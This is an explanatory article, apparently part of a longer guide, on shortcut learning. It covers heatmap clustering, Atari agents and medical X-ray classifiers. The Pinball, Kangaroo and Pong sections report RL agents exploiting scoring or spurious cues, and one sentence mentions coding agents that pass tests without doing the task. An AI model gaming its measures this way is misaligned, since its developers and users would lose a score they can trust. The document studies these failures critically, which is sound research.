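The second eigenvalue is now $(5 - \sqrt{17})/2$, or about 0.44. The graph is in one piece, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, called an eigengap, still indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.44 is roughly $(1, 1, 0.56, -0.56, -1, -1)$. The signs of its entries separate the two groups, and the entries closer to zero mark the two heatmaps that connect them. With more heatmaps, a standard algorithm such as k-means groups them by their entries in several such eigenvectors.

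Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups, so the gap between eigenvalues matters more than how many are exactly zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this with points drawn from four bell curves whose centres lie 2 apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4 they are only close to zero, but the gap after the fourth is still clear. At 0.8 the gap is gone. For the VOC classes they used a normalised Laplacian, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes. Its eigenvalues are interpreted the same way, although their values differ (the first three for the linked triangles are 0, 0.20 and 1.17).

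*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that the 2019 paper gives no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering, and suggests that ordinary clustering algorithms could also work. In its example, a model classified some digits by colour and others by shape, and the heatmaps formed two distinct clusters. One practical argument for spectral clustering is that the eigengap can indicate how many clusters to look for, whereas k-means requires that number in advance.

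### The four clusters for "horse"

For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues for "horse" had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe four strategies:

| Where the relevance lies | Type of picture |
|---|---|
| The horse and its rider | Various |
| The copyright tag | Portrait format |
| The copyright tag | Landscape format |
| Hurdles and other equipment | Riding events |

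Two of the four clusters arguably reflect the same strategy. Portrait and landscape heatmaps have to fit the same square grid, which probably puts the relevance assigned to the tag in different cells. SpRAy finds recurring patterns in heatmaps, so one strategy can produce several clusters.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves, the largest eigenvalue gap came after the first eigenvalue, indicating a single cloud. Neighbouring photographs in it had similar colours and layouts. The tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects the similarity between photographs, but it can hold most of the relevance in this classifier's heatmaps. The neural network's horse heatmaps also formed a single cloud, as one would expect from a model that didn't use the tag.

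Clustering the aeroplane photographs separated planes in a clear sky from planes on the ground. That result alone would have given no reason to suspect the padding.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used the eigenvalues to decide which classes to examine first, ranking the classes by their second eigenvalue from lowest to highest. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" came first and "boat" second. For the network, "aeroplane" was only third, but it had unusually large gaps between its first few eigenvalues. But the eigenvalues showed less clearly than a two-dimensional plot of the heatmaps that the Fisher vector classifier also reacted to plain background in the top left of aeroplane pictures.

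The 2019 paper claims that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The grouping is automatic, but it can't determine whether relying on the rider or the hurdle is valid. Someone still has to look at each cluster, work out what its pictures have in common, and decide whether the model may use it.

### ImageNet

With 1,000 classes, even looking through the eigenvalues takes too long. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) automated this step and applied it to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet. They scored each class by how well its clusters separate, based on the distance between the cluster averages relative to the spread within each cluster. They averaged this score over several ways of dividing up the heatmaps.

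To check the ranking, they looked for artifacts by hand in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of an artifact. In the other two groups, the score predicted artifacts little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had them. The check depended on their judgment of what counts as an artifact.

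| Class | What the cluster had in common |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle, and a second watermark at the bottom right |
| Stole | The heads of shop mannequins |
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn lid with different patterns printed on it |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Jigsaw puzzle | The outlines of the pieces |
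| Swimming trunks | Men's bare upper bodies |

It is debatable whether the jigsaw outlines belong on the list, since a person would also use them to recognise a jigsaw puzzle. The ranking can't replace a person's judgement, because the clusters that stand out most aren't always the problematic ones. Of the 32 clusters for swimming trunks, the top two contained perfectly good pictures of trunks, and the bare torsos came third.

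Anders and colleagues found the torsos by clustering relevance inside the network instead of at the pixels. SpRAy can use LRP relevance from any layer. Laptop lids and grey borders, which look much the same in every picture, separated best at the pixels. The swimming trunks class separated best at an intermediate layer, where units respond to more abstract features.

The method also missed some artifacts that the researchers had planted. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each time colouring a fifth of the pictures of one digit. In most cases where the network had learned the colour, the clusters revealed this. The network trained on coloured eights often mistook other coloured digits for an eight, but its clusters hardly separated.

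Looking for outliers among a network's internal activations, without any explanation method, worked much worse. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. A method for detecting deliberate tampering found the patched pictures barely better than chance. When they instead put the patch on pictures of all kinds and labelled those as aeroplanes, the same method separated the altered pictures from the rest perfectly. It missed the patched aeroplanes because they were still typical aeroplanes, unlike a frog labelled as one.

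### Correcting the model

The simplest correction is to delete the affected pictures and train again, but this also discards anything valid the model could have learned from them. Anders and colleagues describe a method by Ross and colleagues that instead penalizes the model during training whenever its explanations place relevance in a region where it shouldn't be. In explanatory interactive learning, a person looks at explanations during training and supplies copies of the affected pictures with noise in place of the artifact. Other research has shown that people can alter a model to produce any heatmap they like without changing its predictions. A model can therefore avoid a penalty on heatmaps while still using the artifact, a weakness that training on the copies doesn't have.

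Anders and colleagues propose two methods. The first, A-ClArC, adds the artifact to pictures of other classes and continues training. Watermarks then appear across classes, so a watermark no longer helps the model recognise a garbage truck.

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor way to judge such a correction, because the artifact raises that accuracy. A successful correction may therefore lower it, as removing the tags did for the invented Model S, but so might a correction that merely damaged the model. For this reason, Anders and colleagues also tested each model on a set in which every picture contains the artifact.

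In the experiment with coloured digits, all the networks had about 99% accuracy on the ordinary test. When every digit was coloured, some fell to 10%, the accuracy a network gets by always giving the same answer. After the correction, all of them did almost as well on the coloured digits as on the ordinary ones.

The results on 100 ImageNet classes were mixed. On ordinary pictures, the corrected network was not visibly less accurate than a comparison network that had the same extra training without the added artifacts. With jigsaw outlines on every picture, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network's recovered to about 50%. The correction also helped clearly with the Chinese characters and slightly with the mannequins. It made almost no difference for the garbage truck watermark, which had hardly affected accuracy even before the correction.

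The second method, P-ClArC, needs no further training of the network. It takes the activations of one layer for pictures with and without the artifact, and fits a linear classifier that tells them apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $v$ that should represent the artifact. Each new activation $x$ is then replaced by

$$h(x) = x - (v \cdot x)\,v + (v \cdot z)\,v$$

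where $z$ is the average activation of pictures without the artifact. If $v = (1, 0)$, $z = (0.2, 0.5)$ and $x = (3, 0.7)$, the result is $(0.2, 0.7)$. The value along the artifact direction goes back to normal, and the other value is unchanged.

Anders and colleagues applied this to a skin-lesion classifier with a test accuracy of 82%. In its training data, colourful plasters appeared only beside harmless moles, so a plaster next to a melanoma could lead the classifier to call it harmless. They added the plaster direction to the activations of every picture, first without the correction and then with it. At one intermediate layer, the average probabilities were as follows:

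| | Correct class | Harmless mole |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Plaster direction added | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Direction added, then corrected | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The recovery largely follows from the test's design, because the correction removes the same direction that the test adds. Anders and colleagues acknowledge this and use heatmaps to check what the direction represents. At this layer, the direction partly represented the mole itself, even though the probabilities recovered almost completely. At a later layer, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the plasters. A more direct test would be to photograph melanomas with plasters beside them.

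Finding the right direction was harder still in a classifier that labelled faces as male or female with 94% accuracy and used shirt collars as a sign of a man. Nearly all the pictures with collars showed men, so Anders and colleagues computed the direction from men alone. That direction also picked up uncovered ears, and in one picture of a woman, the correction treated a pearl necklace as a collar. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* cites *Navigating Neural Space* (2025), which revisits these direction vectors because they can diverge from the concept they should represent. The citing paper corrects classifiers with generated counterexamples instead.

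At the later layer, the correction fixed 3.1% of the errors on women but introduced errors in 0.9% of the women the classifier had labelled correctly. With 1,000 women and 94% accuracy, that would be about two corrections and eight new errors. Overall accuracy fell. P-ClArC doesn't change the network's weights, so the network can't learn better features to replace the collar. Anders and colleagues therefore don't expect the method to improve performance on new data, and recommend it for estimating how well a model does without the artifact.

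## Atari agents that score high by unintended play

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an agent trained to play the Atari game Video Pinball had learned to beat human scores by shaking the table, without ever using the flippers. Unlike the strategies that relied on the copyright tag and the padded borders, this one did not depend on an accident in how people had collected or prepared pictures.

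An agent of this type learns a game only from its score. Its input is the last four frames in greyscale, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. For every possible action, a five-layer network predicts how many points the agent will collect from then on, counting later points a little less. The agent normally takes the action with the highest prediction, but some of its actions are random: all of them at the start of training, 10% later on. It keeps up to a million past steps in a memory, and training uses random batches of them to bring the predictions closer to

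$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the prediction for action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the points the action earned, $s'$ is the state that followed, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later points. Suppose an action earns 1 point, the best prediction for the next state is 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 10, so if the network had predicted 8, training would raise that prediction. This procedure uses no information about how people play.

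### Pinball without flippers

In Video Pinball, the player uses flippers to keep the ball from falling out at the bottom and can also nudge the table. Nudging too often counts as a tilt, which the game penalises.

The agent first nudges the ball towards a pipe at the top right and gets it through exactly four times. Each pass scores points, and the fourth earns an extra ball. The game then gives no more extra balls until the player loses one. The agent then nudges the ball to a pipe at the top left and bounces it through indefinitely. Each pass on the left scores as much as one on the right, and also raises a bonus that the game awards when the ball is finally lost. The agent nudges just rarely enough to avoid a tilt.

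Lapuschkin and colleagues' LRP heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers. At first, relevance was strongest on the ball and the right-hand pipe. It also fell on a row of icons at the bottom of the screen that change with each pass. After the fourth pass, it shifted from the icons to the left-hand pipe.

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that heatmaps from one game are enough to show that the agent ignores the flippers, while an observer without heatmaps would have to watch many games. This is only partly convincing, because a log of the agent's commands would show how often it used the flippers, without any explanation method.

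The icons are a better example. An observer can see that the agent changes sides after four passes, but not what triggers the change. The network receives only four frames at a time, so it can't keep count and needs some cue on the screen. The heatmaps suggest that the cue is the icons, although the displayed score changes too. Hiding the icons during a game would test this.

### From the ball to the tunnel in Breakout

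In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and scores points. A player who knocks a tunnel through one side of the wall can get the ball above the bricks, where it hits many of them before coming back down. Good human players do this, and so did the trained agent.

Early in a game, nearly all the relevance was on the ball, and the paddle received some only briefly as the ball came down. Later, relevance also appeared on the leftmost column of bricks, where the agent was digging its tunnel. Once the tunnel was open, the space above the wall stayed relevant even while the ball was below the wall.

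Lapuschkin and colleagues then examined how this focus had developed. They trained six networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each, saving a copy of each after every epoch. They gave all the copies the same frames, taken from the early and late parts of a game played by a fully trained network, so they could see how a barely trained agent would respond to a tunnel, which it wouldn't get far enough to encounter in its own games.

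For each object, they computed the relative relevance:

$$r = \frac{R_{\text{obj}} / A_{\text{obj}}}{R_{\text{all}} / A_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $R$ is the total relevance and $A$ the number of pixels, measured for the object in the numerator and for the whole frame in the denominator. If the ball takes up 1% of the frame and has 20% of the relevance, $r$ is 20. A value of 1 means that the object's pixels are no more relevant than the average pixel. Dividing by the frame's average is necessary because better-trained networks predict more points, which increases the total relevance.

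The ball became relevant first, before the networks could play even moderately well. The paddle followed a few epochs later, perhaps because it affects the score only with a delay. The tunnel became relevant after 40 to 50 epochs, around the time the agents began to dig tunnels, and its relevance levelled off at about epoch 80. In a network with one fewer layer for choosing actions, the ball and the paddle also became relevant early, but the tunnel never did. This network played worse than people and missed about one ball in four.

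The predictions themselves, without any heatmap, also indicate that the agent had learned something sensible. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured how much the choice of action mattered at each moment:

$$\Delta q = 1 - \frac{q_{\min}}{q_{\max}}$$

The fraction compares the agent's prediction for the worst action with its prediction for the best. If the agent predicts 10 points for the best action, moving left, and 8 for the worst, $\Delta q$ is 0.2. After two epochs, $\Delta q$ fluctuated with no clear pattern. After 200, it was close to zero except when a falling ball had reached the height at which the agent had to act.

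### Why the gradient maps missed the tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the Breakout analysis with gradient maps, which come from sensitivity analysis. These maps were blurrier and highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself, as one would expect from sensitivity analysis, since moving the ball slightly would change the prediction a lot. The tunnel did not appear in the gradient maps for any of the six networks, so the change in strategy could not be seen in them.

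This counts in favour of LRP, since the agents' play really had changed. But the LRP result depends on which rule is used. A tunnel consists of missing bricks, so its pixels are black, with the value 0, and LRP's basic rule gives them no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a rule at the lowest layer that distributes relevance according to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values.

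This rule lets black pixels receive relevance, but it makes the map less precise. Each unit in the lowest layer covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and the rule spreads the unit's relevance over the whole patch. Some of the tunnel's relevance may therefore belong to the bricks beside it. One could test whether the network responds to the tunnel by putting the missing bricks back into a frame and checking whether the predictions change.

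### The agent that did not launch the next ball

The Breakout agent also had a fault that did not show in its score. After losing a ball, a player has to press "fire" to launch the next one. When few bricks were left, the agent did this only when its paddle was roughly in the middle.

In one recorded game, the agent moved the paddle right to catch a falling ball and missed. Relevance on the paddle, which had peaked during the attempt, dropped to almost nothing. The paddle was now half hidden at the right edge and could go no further, but the agent kept choosing "right". The screen stayed the same, so the network kept receiving the same input and repeating the action, and the game stalled.

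This happened when Lapuschkin and colleagues switched off the random actions. With random actions on, the agent eventually presses "fire" by chance. If 10% of its actions are random and there are four to choose from, that takes 40 decisions on average. The agent makes one decision every four frames, so at 60 frames per second the wait is less than three seconds. The delay doesn't lower the score, and the final score doesn't show that the agent needed luck to continue.

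Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the fault to a lack of training examples with an almost empty wall. The agent must have learned to press "fire" at the start of a game, but it didn't do so when the screen looked different.

### Was the Pinball agent cheating?

Lapuschkin and colleagues use Pinball in their main text to illustrate success that people would consider cheating. But in the appendix, they write that such play is "certainly fine" in an Atari game, and that from the agent's point of view it is a clever way to earn more points.

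The strategy might fail elsewhere, but this is a weak argument against it. A real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong shoves, and a new version of the game might penalize nudging more severely. But nobody trained the agent for a real machine, and a big enough change to the rules would make almost any strategy fail.

The agent stays within the tilt limit, the game's own rule about nudging, so the argument that it cheats depends on an unwritten rule of fair play, for example that a pinball player should use the flippers. Plenty of people might agree with that rule, but nobody included it in the score. The strategy is valid if the aim was the highest score in this version of Video Pinball, but not if the aim was an agent that could play pinball in general, in which case the score was a poor measure of success. Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task raise the same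 dispute.

Kangaroo is a better test of the view that the fault lies in the score, because its manual states the goal. A mother kangaroo has to reach her joey at the top of the screen while monkeys attack her. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report in *HackAtari* that fighting the monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points as pursuing that goal, and that agents learn to punch monkeys. This is a structural conflict in D'Amour and colleagues' terms, because an agent that pursues the manual's goal must score lower than one that fights the monkeys.

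Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, and made the kangaroo start on a random floor. Newly trained agents then learned to reach the joey, which supports the view that the scoring was at fault. But agents trained with only the dangers removed scored 0. Punching monkeys can't have distracted them, because there were none. The joey was probably too far from the original starting point for an agent to reach it by chance and learn that this brings points, so better scoring alone would not have been enough.

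### Pong and the opponent's paddle

Agents learned a questionable strategy in Pong even though the game's score matches its aim. Pong is a simple form of table tennis in which each side moves a paddle up and down and gets a point when the opponent misses the ball.

The computer opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its position is a good indicator of the ball's height. Delfosse and other colleagues had earlier found that agents relied on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and could no longer catch the ball when the opponent was hidden.

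*HackAtari* is a set of altered Atari games for testing such claims. The games' source code isn't public, so Delfosse and colleagues change the values in the game's memory while it runs. In their altered version of Pong, the opponent stands still after hitting the ball and moves again only once the agent has returned it. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. They tested agents trained with PPO, a common learning method that adjusts the choice of actions directly:

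| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO agent trained on the altered version | not reported | 18.1 |
| Human players | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random actions | not reported | −20.1 |

An agent of this kind trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so the game isn't too hard for such agents. The human scores come from as few as three people per game, and these people were bad at Pong. The agent whose score fell by almost 29 points in the altered game was still at about their level.

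Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the experiment confirms the earlier finding. Hiding the opponent and freezing it are different changes that had the same effect, which is reassuring. But both results come from the same research group, and an agent might also fail because the screen looks unfamiliar. A stronger test would move the opponent's paddle away from the ball's height and check whether the agent's paddle follows the opponent's.

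Delfosse and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns during training to pursue something that merely accompanies the intended goal. Their other example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent should collect a coin. They cite work by di Langosco and colleagues in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead. CoinRun generates new levels with different layouts and backgrounds, but this did not prevent the mistake, because variety helps only if it separates the goal from whatever accompanies it.

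The Pinball agent pursued exactly what the score rewarded, so a better score might have prevented the problem. In CoinRun, the score rewarded the intended goal but the agents learned the wrong one from it, and fixing that requires different training levels.

### Easier games, lower scores

An agent may do badly in a changed game because the change made the game harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by using changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. Several of these researchers had also worked on *HackAtari*.

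They tested trained agents on 17 games with up to four variations each, running every version 30 times. For 15 of the games, they also recruited people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15 more. At least eight people played each game. The paper gives the total number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places.

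The table shows average scores before and after the change. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied agents trained with DQN. IMPALA is a method that uses a more complex network.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
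| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

IMPALA lost only three points in Pong, so an agent that learns from pixels doesn't have to rely on the opponent's paddle. But its performance fell by more than half in ten of the 15 games, and the other methods did worse. Even tiny changes sometimes caused trouble. When the shields in Space Invaders moved three pixels to the right, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475, although PPO's fell only from 1,406 to 1,158. People improved in 13 of the 15 games and did clearly worse only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze.

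To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues compute a performance change:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

where $M$ is the player's score and $R$ the score from random actions. In Pong, random actions score −20.6 in both versions. DQN went from 39.6 points above that to 5.6, a change of −86%. People went from 5.4 above to 8.4, a change of +55%. The human gain sounds impressive but amounts to three points, and the uncertainty ranges of the two human scores overlap widely. The people also always played the altered version last, so part of their improvement may be practice.

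These problems are too small to explain the agents' losses. The title's comparison with human intelligence goes too far, however, because each agent was a network that had learned one game from scratch, while people already knew basic things such as what a ball is.

Blüml and colleagues also conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but whether a drop in performance supports this depends on which change caused it. The altered Pong removes a specific shortcut, and the altered Kangaroo removes the monkeys that had been earning the agents points. In Breakout, an agent that can't find the red ball because its brightness is different may still have had a good strategy for balls it could recognise, so its failure doesn't show that it was using the wrong cue.

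Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of on-screen objects and their positions instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but they still did much worse after most gameplay changes, so better vision alone would not have made the agents robust to those changes.

### What a heatmap of an agent can establish

In Pong, the heatmaps highlighted the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues point out that an observer would conclude that the agent attends to everything that matters and understands the game. A heatmap shows which parts of the screen are relevant to the agent's choice, but not how the agent uses them. Blüml and colleagues go further and claim that only altering the game can demonstrate reliance on a shortcut. Atrey and colleagues had already objected in 2020 that interventions often fail to confirm the hypotheses suggested by heatmaps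 of game agents.

The Pong heatmaps did highlight the opponent's paddle, though, and someone could have asked why an agent needs it to return a ball. But people watch their opponents too, so this clue was easy to dismiss. The copyright tag was harder to dismiss because nobody could think of a good reason for a horse classifier to use it.

The Breakout variations allow a rough check of the earlier heatmaps, which put most of the relevance on the ball and, at times, the paddle. Turning those two red ruined DQN's score, but with all the bricks red, DQN scored 144, up from 123. Red bricks didn't hurt PPO either, although i-DQN, a variant of DQN, fell from 259 to 103. For DQN, at least, the heatmaps had highlighted the objects whose appearance mattered most.

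Lapuschkin and colleagues' heatmaps support the claim that the Breakout agent tracked the ball and aimed for a tunnel. They went beyond this evidence when they wrote that the agent's play "clearly embodies" an appropriate understanding of the game. The heatmaps could not show that a similar agent would be nearly helpless if the ball and paddle changed colour.

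## Chest X-ray and factory-inspection models that fail on new data

Blüml and colleagues had to alter games to find out what their agents relied on. Medical researchers can instead use external validation, which tests a model on images from another hospital, where the scanners, patients and staff habits all differ from those at the hospitals that supplied the training data. An internal score comes from new images taken at those original hospitals.

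### Pneumonia scores and hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, carried out an early test of this kind on 158,323 chest X-rays. The X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays and measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

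| Test pictures | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did about as well in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, as on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone, and better than on NIH's alone. Its higher score of 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined X-rays therefore doesn't show that it got worse in Indiana. The combined score is the unusual one, because it is higher than the model's score at either hospital.

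At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. In the combined data, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of those without it did. Suppose someone draws one X-ray of each kind at random and guesses that the one from Mount Sinai shows pneumonia. In 73% of draws, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the guess is right. In about 2%, the hospitals are reversed and the guess is wrong. In the remaining 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and a random guess is right half the time. Overall, knowing only the hospital gives the right answer about 86% of the time. Zech and colleagues ranked the test X-rays by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861.

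Part of the difference between the hospitals was real, since most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Labelling probably contributed too, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted one as positive whenever the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The pneumonia model could use the difference only if it could tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test pictures and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture strongly indicated the hospital, but covering it would probably not have made the hospital much harder to identify. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH picture were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.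 That figure may be too high, because the network's last layer mixes information from neighbouring regions.

Using data from only one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they reviewed the images afterwards.

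This shows that a network can recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model did. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
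|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is the study's best evidence. Pneumonia should be no easier to see in the unbalanced sets, so the higher internal scores most likely came from recognising the hospital. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the uncertainty ranges for the balanced set (0.65 to 0.82) and the most unbalanced one (0.55 to 0.73) overlap.

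### COVID-19 classifiers from 2020

Early in the pandemic, several groups published classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Their training data had an extreme form of the problem with the pneumonia data, because the positive images came from one source and the negative images from another. On such data, a model that recognises only the source gets an AUC of 1.

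DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They took 408 positive X-rays from a GitHub collection that other researchers had assembled mostly from figures in scientific articles, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH data collected before the pandemic. For the external test, they used two collections from the Valencia region of Spain. The AUC was 0.992 on the internal test and 0.76 on the external one. When they trained classifiers on the Spanish data instead, the AUC fell from 0.995 internally to 0.70 externally, although they had expected this data to be safer for training because all the X-rays came from one region.

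DeGrave and colleagues write that the first classifier lost half its performance. They must mean performance above guessing, which fell from 0.49 to 0.26. A news article from their department at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021) misleadingly describes this as accuracy "reduced by half".

A drop this large could have other causes. Scientific articles tend to show clear cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. When DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the drop remained. It also remained with simpler networks.

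They then used expected gradients, an attribution method that compares an image with many COVID-negative training images and estimates how much each pixel contributed to the difference in the model's output. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the bottom corners of the image, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are letters or tokens that show the patient's left or right side.

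They also trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. These networks changed the brightness of the lungs, as real disease would, but they also often added or removed markers and changed the edges of the image. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the new class, although this doesn't show which changes mattered.

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays one feature at a time and measured the change in the model's log odds, the logarithm of the probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of its absence. When they swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative image, the negative image's log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to 50%. The positive image's log odds fell from 10 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%. In another negative image, moving the shoulders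 up to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, raised the log odds by about 6.5 but left the probability below 1%.

As a control, which the horse experiment lacked, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the markers. None lowered the positive picture's output as much as the marker did, and four raised the negative picture's output more than the marker did. The marker's effect is therefore unlikely to come from damage to the picture, at least in this pair.

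These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. At least one such model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### What a second hospital can't settle

A model can also do well at a new hospital by relying on a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If COVID-19 is more common in men in both datasets, a model that recognises men will do better than chance on both. Such cues may account for part of the external AUC of 0.76. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they did not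 measure that share.

Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which many of the NIH X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier that detects tubes could pass an external test at any hospital that treats its patients the same way, but in an emergency department it would miss the patients who have not been treated yet. Testing it on untreated patients would expose the problem, but a second hospital's archive might contain few of them.

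A fall in accuracy does not always point to a shortcut. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* (2026) describes a screening model for eye diseases that had internal AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 but got only 44 of 68 cases right at a clinic. Its developers think the main cause was that images of the same patient had ended up in both the training and test sets. When they kept each patient's images in one set, average precision fell from 0.976 to 0.642 on data from the same hospital. The clinic also had a much larger share of healthy patients.

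Many recent models perform almost as well on new data. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (2026), networks trained on one large X-ray collection lost 0.9 to 2.7 points of AUC, on a scale of 100, when tested on two others. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviews six studies, several with similarly small losses. For instance, a classifier that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza and healthy lungs in CT scans dropped from 0.91 to 0.90. The 2020 collapse in performance was therefore not typical of medical imaging, and was largely due to how people had assembled the data. But a classifier that detects chest tubes instead of disease would also show small losses.

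### A foundation model and the text on X-rays

Instead of training a classifier from scratch, many developers now train a small one on the output of a foundation model. The foundation model turns each picture into a list of numbers called a representation, which the classifier takes as input. A fault in the representation can affect every classifier built on it, rather than just one.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults in models that learn without task-specific labels. One was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers trained further on radiology images and captions. CLIP had learned to match images from the internet with the text beside them.

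Kauffmann and colleagues recreated the data shortage of early 2020, using COVID-19 X-rays from the GitHub collection and negative X-rays from GitHub and NIH. Their test set had 70 positive and 70 negative X-rays. A linear classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positives and negatives) of 88.6%.

The model classified all 45 NIH negatives correctly but called 10 of the 25 GitHub negatives positive, a false positive rate of 40%. Balanced accuracy on the GitHub pictures alone was 75.2%. With only 25 GitHub negatives, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 61%. The difference between the sources is much more certain. If the source made no difference, the chance of all ten false positives falling on GitHub pictures would be about one in 120,000.

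The overall score thus depends on the mix of negatives. It would have been about 96% with NIH negatives only, and a hospital with varied patients should expect closer to 75%.

### Attributing a similarity to pairs of features

A representation makes no diagnosis, so LRP, the attribution method from the horse comparison, has no class score to start from. Kauffmann and colleagues explain the similarity of two pictures instead. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of picture $x$, the similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is

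$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

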